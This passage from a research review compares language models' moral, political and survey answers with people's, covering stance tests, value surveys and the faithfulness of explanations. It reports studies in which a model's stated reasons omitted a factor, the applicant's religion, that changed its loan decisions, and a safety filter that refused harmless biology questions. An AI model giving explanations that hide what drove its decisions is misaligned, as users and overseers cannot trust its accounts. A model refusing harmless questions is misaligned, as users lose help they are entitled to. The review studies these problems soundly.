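Some of the scenes showed someone breaking a convention but not a moral rule, such as using an old rotary phone and refusing to buy a new one. Only the models from Meta and xAI rated these scenes at least as harshly as people did, while the others gave them an average rating of about 0. Treating such breaches as harmless may be morally defensible, but it doesn't reflect the mild disapproval that makes a convention a social norm.

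The human ratings come from one sample of Americans, published in 2015. Everyday norms have become more permissive, so part of the growing distance between newer models and this sample could reflect changes in people's views.

### Swedish political proposals

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 107 political proposals, such as adopting the euro, before Sweden's election in September 2026. Its method, adapted from *IssueBench* (2025), measures the stance of a model's writing instead of asking for its opinion. Each proposal appeared in 77 writing tasks, from essays to Instagram captions, and in three versions: neutral, in favour and against. Across the six models, this made 148,302 requests, all in Swedish. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each text on a five-step scale, scored from −2 (only opposing arguments) to +2 (only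 supporting arguments). Human coders had not yet finished checking a sample of these labels.

The table covers the neutral requests. The first column counts the proposals on which at least half of a model's texts were balanced, and the second counts those on which at least half gave only supporting arguments. The last two columns compare each model's average scores with those of the other five models.

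| Model | Mostly balanced | Mostly one-sided support | Average correlation with other models | Average difference from other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 77 | 2 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

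OpenAI's model and Grok stand out for different reasons. OpenAI's model ranked the proposals much as the others did, but usually wrote balanced texts, so its scores were closer to zero. Grok ranked the proposals differently. It was more supportive of requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants (an average of +1.22, against −0.03 for the other five models), of banning burqas in public (+1.36 against +0.54) and of prison sentences for children (+1.40 against +0.63).

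No model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals, even leaving the EU or leaving NATO. When asked to write about a proposal, models tend to argue for it, so a positive score doesn't indicate political support. Since Grok wrote the most one-sided support overall, its strong support for strict policies could partly reflect its style. But a general habit of agreeing can't explain why Grok was more negative than the others about introducing a third legal gender (−0.46 against +0.83).

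Even that score is an average of mixed results. Grok received 77 requests for texts on a third legal gender and wrote 12 that were supportive, 25 that were balanced and 37 that were opposed, refusing the other three. The stance of a text depended on the writing task as well as the model. When the request specified a side, all six models usually took it, at least 83% of the time for arguments in favour and at least 97% for arguments against. The differences between developers therefore matter most to users who don't say what they want to argue.

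### Whose views the models are nearest to

Early comparisons, such as GlobalOpinionQA (Esin Durmus and colleagues, 2023) and *Which Humans?* (Mohammad Atari and colleagues, 2023), treated each country as a unit. Researchers usually concluded that models' answers are closest to those of people in countries that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.

In August 2024, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues gave eleven models 400 rules of thumb about social and moral behaviour and compared their answers with those of 100 Americans (*How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, 2025). Nine models answered most like people aged 18 to 29, and the other two most like people in their thirties. Eight answered most like people earning $75,000 to $100,000, and the other three most like those earning under $30,000.

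These results are weak evidence about the models' own views, because the researchers asked the models what share of people would agree with each rule. Wording also affected the answers a great deal. When the researchers put descriptions of the five answer options in a table, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average error on one group of rules fell from 1.73 steps to 0.61. The models agreed with one another slightly more than the people did. On an index where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the models scored 0.11 to 0.16 and the people scored −0.03.

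A much larger study is *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), which uses the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel to the European Social Survey. The researchers put 47 questions about values and opinions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, counting one Mistral model twice because they tested it at two levels of reasoning effort. They asked every question 20 times in English and took each model's most common answer. For a question with *R* options, the match between a person and a model was

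$$1 - \frac{|a_{\text{person}} - a_{\text{model}}|}{R}$$

where each *a* is an answer's position on the scale. The researchers averaged this over the questions that all the models had answered.

The models' average scores ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7. The formula gives higher scores to answers near the middle of the scale. If people's answers are spread evenly over five options, a model that picks the middle one scores 0.76 and one that picks an end scores 0.60. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large often picked the midpoint, so the ranking doesn't show that Claude's values are more European. A model's developer also didn't predict its score well, since Mistral Large scored 0.71 and Mistral Medium 0.58.

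Comparing groups of people for the same model is more revealing, and the results were largely similar across models. The models' answers were generally closer to the views of people with more education and income, white-collar workers, and less religious people. The gap in similarity was 0.051 between Protestants and the lowest-scoring religious groups, Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians, and 0.039 between people who said they lived most and least comfortably on their income. It was only about 0.01 between women and men. Models differed in whether they were closer to younger or older people.

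Average match varied more between countries than between any of these groups. The gap between Sweden, with the highest average match, and Bulgaria, with the lowest, was 0.09, or about half a point on a six-option question. Wightman and colleagues then reweighted the respondents so that every country had a similar mix of ages, incomes, religions and other traits. The differences between countries barely changed, so they don't arise simply because Sweden, for example, has more highly educated people.

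The idea that models mirror the people who write most of the internet only partly fits the results. Models closely matched people who spend the most time online, but they also matched people who spend little or no time online well. They matched people living on farms or in the countryside better than those in big cities.

The choice of questions may also partly explain the common pattern. The researchers dropped eight questions because at least one model never gave a usable answer, most of them about controversial topics or particular institutions. Claude Opus 4.7 gave no valid answer to 21% of all requests, compared with 1% for Mistral Large. The comparison therefore leaves out some of the questions on which developers' choices may differ most.

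Closeness to a political party is even harder to interpret. In the Swedish study, the Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, although the centre-right Moderates were almost as close to Grok. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant. The parties' positions were scored −2, −1, 1 or 2, with no neutral option, so a model that was neutral on everything would be between 1 and 2 points from every party. All the measured distances, from 1.45 to 1.92, fall in this range. A party that often gave moderate answers would also look closer to a neutral model, whatever its politics. Bruinsma and colleagues therefore conclude that no model clearly favoured a party. They note that in similar US research, all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans.

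### Whether models reflect their creators

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) make the boldest claim about developers in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden, in each of the United Nations' six official languages that the model supported. In a new conversation, they gave each model its own description and had it rate the writer's probable view of the person, from very negative to very positive. They then grouped the people by tags such as support for human rights or for a free market.

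Models made in Western countries were relatively favourable to people associated with equality, minority groups and human rights, while models made in Arab countries were relatively unfavourable to them. American models prompted in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians much more favourably than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did. The Chinese models rated many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably than the American models did.

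The same model could assess people differently in Arabic and in French, so differences between developers can't explain all the variation. But models from different regions also differed when results were averaged over languages. Buyl and colleagues infer that developers' choices matter as well as the text available in each language. One weakness is that the models rated their own descriptions, so a difference between two models could come from how they describe a person or how they interpret the description.

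Models from companies in the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini.

Later studies group the companies differently. Kirgis found that xAI's and Meta's models were relatively close to the American public, while the newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were further away. In the Swedish study, Claude's positions resembled Gemini's, and Grok was the outlier. The methods differ and the models have changed, so a company's place in any one study may not be a lasting trait.

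Grok is the model that most clearly matches its developer's stated aims. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Moa Johansson, a co-author of the Swedish study, points out that Elon Musk, xAI's owner, has said he wants Grok to be closer to his own political views. Johansson sees more of those values in Grok's texts. A stated aim followed by a matching result is better evidence of intent than a difference between models alone, but it doesn't show how the company achieved the result.

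### Separating the possible causes

Developers use different training text, example replies, raters and written rules. Many also add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Any of these, or several together, could cause a difference between two models. Buyl and colleagues say they didn't try to identify causes because too little is known about how most of the models were made. Kirgis suggests that models may be lenient about disloyalty because companies train them to value honesty, which often conflicts with loyalty, but Kirgis has no way to test this.

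Researchers can rule out some causes of differences between models by how they run a test. Wightman and colleagues used no system prompt, so system prompts can't explain the differences they found. But this makes the test less like ordinary use, because most people use chatbots with a system prompt.

A difference between two models' answers may come from a separate filter rather than from the models themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 refused many harmless biology questions that Claude Sonnet 4 answered, including a request for a study plan in synthetic biology. They attribute this mainly to a separate safety filter that Anthropic had added to Opus 4. A researcher who didn't know about the filter might conclude that the two models had different values.

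The ideal experiment would combine each company's data with each company's rules. Suppose that company A's model supports a proposal in 70% of its answers and company B's in 40%. With invented results for the two mixed models, the experiment might look like this:

| | A's rules | B's rules |
|---|---|---|
| A's data | 70% | 45% |
| B's data | 65% | 40% |

Switching from A's rules to B's lowers support by 25 points with either company's data, and switching from A's data to B's lowers it by 5 points with either set of rules, so the rules explain most of the gap. But suppose the model with B's data and A's rules had supported the proposal only 45% of the time. Changing either the data or the rules in A's model would then lower support by 25 points, but changing both would lower it by only 30, so there would be no single correct way to divide the gap between data and rules.

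Outsiders can't run this experiment on commercial models, but they can study models whose developers publish the training data. Ceron and colleagues examined three open model families from different developers, with no training data in common, and found that their stances on eight policy issues mostly leaned the same way. The main exception was Pythia, which slightly favoured restricting migration. The researchers suggest that models resemble one another because different collections of web text have similar political content. This helps explain the shared outlook, but is less useful for explaining why commercial models differ. Models may also become more alike when developers train them on one another's output, since Liu and colleagues showed that a model can pick up another's leanings even from its answers to maths problems.

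*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) holds the pretraining text constant by comparing base models with their aligned versions, in seven pairs. The internal activity of every base model already distinguished text about each of the five original moral foundations. Alignment training changed these patterns in ways that varied between model families. However, a model that can tell loyalty from fairness doesn't necessarily give either one more weight, so this result is more about where models' moral concepts come from than where their verdicts come from.

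Training several models from one base gives better evidence about cause. Bhatia and colleagues did this with Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and both companies' models shifted towards whichever stance was common in the fine-tuning data. In this experiment, that data had a more consistent effect than the company that built the base model. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

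In the same researchers' experiment with opposing replies, direct preference optimisation made a Llama model much more supportive of immigration when the supporting replies were rated higher. When the researchers reversed the ratings, it moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, because earlier fine-tuning had made opposition rare. Two companies could therefore use the same ratings and get different results if their earlier fine-tuning differed, as in the second version of the invented example.

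The effect of written rules is harder to isolate. Zhang and colleagues tested five OpenAI models against the company's published rules, using Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, one of the tested models, as judges. All five models complied on 76% of 1,000 randomly chosen requests, but on only 18% of requests where they disagreed strongly. Any two judges agreed on whether a reply followed the rules in 68% to 77% of cases. Models that share one set of rules can evidently still behave quite differently, in part because the rules leave room for interpretation.

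A more direct test would train two copies of one model, each under a different company's rules, keep everything else the same, and ask both the same contested questions. If the copies differed about as much as the companies' own models do, the rules could account for the gap. If they barely differed, the training data or the raters would be more likely causes.

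## Whether models' explanations give the reasons people give

Two people can agree that a man was wrong to read his sister's diary, one because he had promised not to and the other because it would hurt her. Their answers would be the same in a survey that recorded only verdicts. But they would disagree if he had made no promise, or if his sister would never find out. A model that gives the same verdicts as people for different reasons may likewise disagree with them about other cases.

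*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that GPT-4o's arguments for and against possible answers to common-sense questions changed how plausible people considered those answers. Someone who asks a chatbot about the diary usually gets a verdict with fluent reasons for it, and may assume that most people would give the same reasons.

Whether a model's explanation matches the reasons people give is separate from whether it is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what produced the model's answer. A model could state the most common human reason even though something else produced its answer, or it could accurately report a reason that few people give.

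### Which values people and models mention

Russo and colleagues collected 51,776 judgments that commenters had left on 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, an average of 32 per dilemma. Each judgment included a verdict and a reason, and the researchers asked ten models for both.

The researchers compared the reasons people and models gave with an existing classifier that labels the moral values a text appeals to. The classifier produced 3,783 different expressions, many of them near-duplicates, such as the emotional well-being of two different people. Software grouped the expressions by meaning and five annotators corrected the groups, which left 60 values. The table shows the ten values that models mentioned most, plus freedom, which was in the top ten for people but not for models.

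| Value | Share of models' mentions | Share of people's mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Compassion | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Harmony | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Honesty | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| Integrity | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Justice | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| Responsibility | 3.2% | outside the top ten |
| Freedom | outside the top ten | 2.1% |
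| Total for each group's top ten | 81.6% | 35.2% |

Nine of the ten values that models mention most often are also among people's ten most common. But almost two-thirds of people's mentions fall outside their top ten, compared with less than a fifth of the models'. People bring up inclusivity, communication and child welfare, among other values, relatively more often than models do.

The gap in variety was widest on dilemmas that divided people, because people drew on a wider range of values there while models used the same few as usual. The models' verdicts also matched people's least on these dilemmas. A narrow set of reasons may lead to one-sided verdicts, but something else could narrow both, such as alignment training that concentrates a model's answers.

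The method may exaggerate the gap somewhat. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each dilemma in a neutral form, to stop models from recognising the forum, and kept only the retellings that it no longer recognised. The commenters had read the original posts, and details missing from the retellings may have prompted some of their rarer reasons. The boundaries between values are also blurry. Autonomy and freedom count separately, as do care, compassion and well-being, and different groupings would change both totals. Still, neither problem seems large enough to explain the difference between 82% and 35%. The reliance on Reddit commenters is a more serious limitation, because people who choose to judge strangers' dilemmas there may not reason like everyone else.

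A single reply from a model can still look broader than a single reply from a person. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared people's and language models' answers to a survey question about how drone operators should handle personal data. The median model answer covered four themes and the median human answer one, but the models' answers were more similar to one another (0.54 on average) than people's were (0.35). If ten people each give a different reason and a model gives the same four of those reasons in ten replies, each of the model's replies contains more reasons than any person's. Yet the other six reasons never appear, and a reader who sees only one reply can't tell that the rest omit them too.

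### Giving models a sample of human values

Russo and colleagues also tried to widen the range of reasons the models give, using a method they call Dynamic Moral Profiling. The method starts from how often each of the 60 values appears in people's reasons overall and adjusts these frequencies for the dilemma's topic. For each answer, it uses the adjusted frequencies to draw a random profile of a few values with weights that add up to 1, such as honesty (0.5), harmony (0.3) and freedom (0.2). The researchers then prompt the model to judge the dilemma using that profile.

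The top ten values' share of mentions fell from 81.6% to 51.3%, which is unsurprising because the prompts told the models which values to use. The effect on verdicts is more interesting because the profiles contained no verdicts. The average gap between people's and models' shares of "acceptable" verdicts was 8 percentage points, compared with 22 for the best earlier method, which used a panel of several models. On the most divisive dilemmas, the gap fell from 31 points to 5.

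Varied instructions tend to produce varied verdicts, and on an evenly split dilemma almost any extra variation brings a model closer to people. Variation can't be the whole explanation, though, because profiles the researchers built from the six broad categories of moral foundations theory did no better than the earlier methods. The specific values seem to matter, although six categories also allow less variation than 60.

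The method needs a large collection of human reasons, and the researchers took theirs from the same dataset they used for testing. Nobody knows how well it would work on a subject without such a collection. The method also works across many answers, but most users read only one. If that answer came from an unusual profile, the user would get an unusual opinion with no sign that it was unusual.

### The same verdict on different grounds

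*Agreement Is Not Alignment* compares people's and models' reasons case by case. It uses 500 short items from ETHICS, an older collection of moral questions, with 100 from each of five areas. Three people judged each item, and the leading models usually matched the majority verdict. In three of the areas, people and models also chose their reasons from a fixed list, which makes the reasons easy to compare.

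One item asks whether a driver is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth, and the driver says no because the car is stolen. All three annotators and all seven models rejected this excuse. Two of the annotators classified it as irrelevant, since stealing a car has no bearing on whether one owes the toll. Every model classified it as morally wrong because of the theft.

The same pattern appeared across the items about duties and excuses. People's most common classification was "irrelevant" (37.9%), whereas the leading models answered "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. When people cited a moral principle for these items, it was most often keeping promises (26.9%). Models cited that principle much less often, and cited harm, respect and justice more. For everyday wrongdoing, both groups cited harm most, but the leading models cited respect more often than people did (25.7% against 18.4%).

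If a model describes every breach as harm or disrespect, its readers don't learn that promises and returned favours create obligations between particular people. The models' verdicts sometimes differ from people's too. All the annotators thought that someone who had sold a customer a nice truck deserved a recommendation from the customer. The leading models disagreed, as if only a formal agreement could create such a claim.

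However, people also differ a lot in the reasons they give. Where judges could choose several principles, the researchers measured overlap as the number of principles that both judges chose, divided by the number that either chose. If one judge picks harm and respect and another picks harm and honesty, their overlap is 1/3. Where judges had to choose a single reason, the score is the share of pairs of judges who chose the same one.

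| Type of reason | Two people | A person and a model | Two leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday wrongdoing | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Principles, duties and excuses | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Single reason, duties and excuses | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Single reason, justice | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

A model's reasons overlap with a person's only a little less than another person's would. The models differ from people mainly in agreeing more with one another, especially on principles. Replacing a group of people with a group of models would therefore lose much of the variety in their reasons, even if each model seemed reasonable on its own.

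The comparison uses limited human data. The three judges for each item came from a pool of only five, all with a broadly Central European background, and the researchers picked items that they thought raised real moral questions. Some of the toll-booth difference may also come from how judges interpret the categories, because stealing a car is both morally wrong and irrelevant to the toll.

Other studies have also found that models' explanations differ from people's. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked people and two models to evaluate a character in a scenario about gender and medicine. In answers that condemned the character, "sexist" was among people's five most frequent words but not among either model's. The models tended to use more detached words, such as "gender" and "outdated". In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026),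 models that simulated people's design preferences gave different justifications from real people, whether or not the preferences matched.

*HEART* (2026) reports a more favourable result. People and models chose the better of two replies to someone seeking emotional support and explained their choice. When they agreed on the better reply, they also agreed 68% of the time on whether to mention a given theme. But this figure counts a theme that both left out as agreement. Two judges who each mentioned a random fifth of the themes would also agree 68% of the time (0.2² + 0.8²). The result is impressive only if the themes came up often enough to make chance agreement much lower.

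### Reasons in free text

Lists of values and principles miss whatever the researchers didn't think to include. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, developed a method that finds the categories in the text itself. They tested it on Goodreads book reviews, which are about taste more than norms but contain many opinions supported by reasons.

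The method splits reviews into sentences and groups those with similar meanings into "aspects", such as complaints that a book is too long. It then calculates the share of each review's sentences that belongs to each aspect, and sorts reviews with similar shares into five groups, which the researchers call perspectives. They formed the groups for each book from 1,000 human reviews and kept another 500 for comparison.

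When Gemini 2.5 wrote as a series of invented people, its reviews contained 97.9% of the aspects found in human reviews, the best result on aspects. But they covered only 33.8% of the perspectives, while human reviews that the researchers had set aside covered 97.6%.

An invented example with three readers and three model-written reviews shows how both figures can be true.

| Review | Praise for the characters | Complaints about the pace | Regret at buying the book |
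|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Reader 2 | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Reader 3 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Model, review 1 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Model, review 2 | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Model, review 3 | 80% | 10% | 10% |

The model's reviews cover all three aspects, since one sentence is enough to cover an aspect. But a review's perspective depends on what most of it expresses, and all three of the model's reviews are mostly praise. They therefore share Reader 1's perspective and miss those of the other two readers, including the disappointment that fills a disappointed reader's review. Praise is also overrepresented, making up 80% of the model's sentences but 40% of the readers'.

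Some of the gap may come from length, because a one-sentence review covers a single aspect and a long review usually covers several. The researchers also chose the number of perspectives. The star ratings don't depend on length or on that choice, and they support the general finding. In a test on ten books, GPT-4.1's invented reviewers gave an average of 3.48 stars, almost the same as real readers (3.52), but the standard deviation of their ratings was 0.70, about half the readers' 1.30.

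Majer and colleagues argue that models were trained on enough reviews to do better. They estimate that a web corpus used to train the open OLMo models contains about 150,000 Goodreads reviews. But for the 100 books in the main test, they found only 612 pages with a full review, or about eight for each of the 77 books that had any. Models may have learned how varied book reviews are in general without learning what divided the readers of a particular book.

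### Moral ventriloquism

Even if a model's explanations perfectly matched the reasons people give, that would not show where the explanations come from. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) propose in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* that alignment training teaches models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself. They call this "moral ventriloquism".

Researchers gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including that of Heinz, who considers stealing a drug to save his wife's life. Other models then sorted more than 600 answers into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at stages 1 and 2 reason from punishment and self-interest, those at stages 3 and 4 from what others expect and from rules, and those at stages 5 and 6 from abstract principles such as universal rights.

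| Stages | Models' answers | Typical human reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2, punishment and self-interest | 1% | about 15% |
| 3–4, expectations and rules | 13% | about 65% |
| 5–6, abstract principles | 86% | about 20% |

If these figures are roughly right, models' explanations rarely include the kind of reason that makes something a social norm. Many people would say that you shouldn't play music aloud on a train because it isn't done, or because other passengers would think badly of you. A model's explanation is more likely to cite respect for others' autonomy. That may be a better philosophical reason, but it does less to explain why most people use headphones.

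The evidence that models' moral language doesn't reflect moral reasoning is weaker. Kasat and colleagues found that every model scored at nearly the same stage on all six dilemmas, which they take as a sign that models don't respond to the particular dilemma. But a stage describes the type of reason, not its content, so a philosopher who discussed property rights in one dilemma and honesty in another could score at stage 5 on both. A few models, such as Llama 4 Scout, also gave high-stage reasons for choices typical of lower stages, but overall, models' reasons and choices were fairly strongly associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1).

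The researchers also acknowledge that Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what alignment training rewards, so a high score could reflect either good reasoning or imitation. They note that the scoring models had been through similar training, and that the study can't show that alignment training is the cause. Its closest evidence is that a model tuned for programming used a sparser moral vocabulary than the general-purpose models.

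*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* suggests that moral concepts can affect a model's answers, not just its vocabulary. The researchers found the internal pattern that a model uses to represent each of five moral foundations, such as care or loyalty, and made that pattern stronger or weaker while the model filled in a moral questionnaire. The model's ratings for that foundation rose or fell steadily in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. This doesn't establish that the reasons a model writes for a particular verdict are the ones that produced it.

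Models' reasons also vary less between languages than one might expect. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, had models reason about moral questions in six languages. Qwen 3.5 27B, the model they examined most closely, reasoned mainly about consequences in Arabic, Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, and duties came first only in Hindi. The verdicts varied more. On questions that native speakers had also answered, the models' agreement with the majority of speakers (where 1 is perfect) was 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. A user who writes in Arabic therefore probably gets an explanation that isn't typical of Arabic speakers. The study didn't collect explanations from speakers of each language, so it doesn't show how far the models' reasons were from theirs.

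### Whether the stated reason produced the answer

A faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a test. They asked 18 models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease, along with an explanation. Other models then had to predict the first model's answer to a slightly different case, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removed:

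$$\frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

where each *A* is the share of correct predictions. If predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 85% with them, the score is 0.05/0.20, or 25%.

Every model's average score was above zero, with a range of 11% to 37%. This is good evidence that the explanations are more than decoration. But the scores depended heavily on the subject, averaging 42.8% for questions about diabetes and only 6.0% for moral dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group of people or another.

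In one of those dilemmas, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 stayed on course and explained that, with equal numbers, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The men died both times, so the principle can't explain both choices. The explanation still sounds convincing because many people believe that causing a death is worse than allowing one.

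In a further experiment, researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For each model family, the substitutes kept roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. For the GPT-5 models, the score fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. The benefit that was lost suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that other models lack. But explanations seem to convey mostly the reasons that usually go with an answer, which another model can supply equally well. Those reasons might still be accurate if the models make decisions in similar ways.

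Explanations can also leave out something that affected the answer. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) changed one detail at a time in job, loan and university applications, looking for details that altered the decisions of seven models but that the models didn't give as reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio a serious obstacle in the application it rejected, but said other strengths outweighed the same ratio in the one it approved.

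A single pair like this could be chance, since models don't always repeat their answers. But across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. Nobody could have found this effect by reading the explanations. The effect is small, however, so for most applicants the stated financial reasons may well have been the real ones.

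A model's verdict also depends on how the question is asked. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) studied 2,939 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum and tested four models with prompts that differed only in structure, such as whether the explanation came before the verdict. Two structured versions of the prompt produced the same verdict 67.6% of the time. Retelling a dilemma from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts, while repeating the same prompt changed the verdict on 4% to 13% of dilemmas. An explanation that discusses only the conflict between the people involved therefore omits part of what determined the verdict. Asking for the explanation first may give it more influence on the verdict, which could make the explanation more faithful.

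Models' explanations can become more faithful and more like people's at the same time. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to explain a decision by editing the input so that their own answer would change. Each doubling of model size was associated with a 12-point rise in how often the edit worked, and larger models' explanations also overlapped more with people's. Mayne and colleagues found a similar trend among small models but no clear one among leading commercial models. Size may therefore improve faithfulness up to a point, beyond which more capable models aren't reliably more faithful.

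The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that many of these tests assume a model will answer the same question the same way every time. A low score can therefore mean that the model is inconsistent rather than that its explanation is false. Mayne and colleagues checked this for two open models and concluded that inconsistency accounted for less than half of the shortfall. The position paper also notes that asking for an explanation can affect how well a model answers.

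### Tracing explanations to training text

Another way to find out where an explanation comes from is to search the training data. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. The tool finds long, distinctive passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data, and shows the documents that contain them.

Farid and colleagues compared 26,382 moral answers in English from OLMo 2 32B with training documents. Only about 3.1% of the text matched, mostly in the middle of the reasoning rather than in the final verdict. Answers that agreed with the reference judgments had about as much matching text as those that didn't. The model was evidently not repeating memorized verdicts.

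This doesn't mean that the reasons were new, because a search for identical passages misses the same reason in different words. For example, it would not connect "It's her house, so it's her decision" with "the homeowner has the final say". Farid and colleagues also acknowledge that a match doesn't establish that a document caused a judgment. A phrase such as "it is important to consider the feelings of everyone involved" could appear in thousands of documents, none of which had any special influence on the answer.

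The tracing tool can confirm that a particular wording exists in the training data and let a reader see who used it and in what context. It can't show how many people hold an opinion, because a single newspaper column may appear on fifty websites. More than 90% of the matching documents came from a large web crawl, but the biggest source tends to supply the most matches whatever the model learned from it.

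Retraining the model without the documents that express a given reason would be a stronger test, but deciding which documents express it is hard. For now, tracing can identify possible sources of an explanation but can't show which of them influenced it.

### What "many people think that" means

Models often attribute a reason to other people, as in "many people think that phone calls on trains are inconsiderate". These apparent claims about public opinion can arise in very different ways.

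A model's statement that "many people" hold a view is a report if the model is passing on the result of a survey that was in the conversation or that it looked up. A reader can then check the source. Otherwise, the statement may be an inference from patterns in the training text. Such an inference is more reliable for familiar American norms, which models estimate well, than for, say, manners in Algeria.

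A model may also use "many people think" as a stock phrase, learned from writers who often introduce opinions this way without checking how many people hold them. Alignment training can reinforce this, since companies want their models to present several perspectives on contested questions. A model could then write "many people" before any view that deserves a mention, whether 60% of the public holds it or 10%.

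When a model says what people think without citing a source, it seems safest to assume that this is only a way of speaking. Models' explanations draw on a narrow set of values, use a similar style for very different dilemmas, and sometimes state principles that the model's choices contradict. Their remarks about other people are probably not much better grounded, but this is an argument by analogy, because these studies didn't test such remarks directly.

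A fairly simple direct test would be to have a model freely discuss questions that good surveys cover, and record when it writes "most people", "many people" or "some people". If the wording followed the survey figures, the phrases would be informative about public opinion. If "many people" came up as often for views held by 10% as for views held by 60%, it would show only that the model had learned to mention the view. Researchers could also put an invented survey result in the prompt and see whether the wording changed. Until someone does this, a user who wants to know how many people hold a view would do better to ask the model for a percentage and a source, and check the source.

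## What is gained by pooling several models

Someone who doubts one model's account of what people think can ask several others. Depending on the question, pooling their answers might give a better estimate of an average, such as how appropriate Americans consider reading in church. It might also give a longer list of the views people hold, or show what share of people hold each one.

Pooling several models should give better averages, because errors that differ between models cancel out, and longer lists of views, because one model may mention a view that another leaves out. Neither reason applies to the share of models that give a particular answer. If 600 of a pollster's 1,000 respondents say yes, this is evidence about a country because the pollster drew the respondents from its population. Nobody draws models from a population, and no model stands for a known number of people. If six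 out of ten models call a behaviour acceptable, the 60% describes only those ten models. Replacing two of them could change the figure to 40% or 80% without any change in public opinion.

### Averaging models that make similar errors

Suppose that *n* models estimate the same average rating, and that model *i*'s estimate is wrong by $e_i$. The pooled estimate is then wrong by the mean of these errors. If every model's error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the pooled error is

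$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{e_1+\dots+e_n}{n}\right)=\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2}=\frac{\sigma^2\,(1+(n-1)\rho)}{n}$$

The term $n\sigma^2$ comes from the models' individual variances, and the other term comes from the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of models. The variance of the average falls to σ²/*n* when errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), but pooling leaves it at σ² when they are identical (ρ = 1).

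The average of *m* models with unrelated errors has variance σ²/*m*. Setting this equal to the formula above shows how many such models a pool is worth:

$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

In the study of everyday American norms by Strimling and colleagues, the six correlations between four models' errors average 0.49. The four models are therefore equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones (4/2.47, where 2.47 is 1 + 3 × 0.49). The table shows how little further models would add. Its last two columns give the typical error (the standard deviation) as a percentage of a single model's.

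| Models in the pool | Independent models they are worth | Typical error if ρ = 0.49 | Typical error if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1.3 | 86% | 71% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 79% | 50% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 74% | 32% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 70% | 10% |

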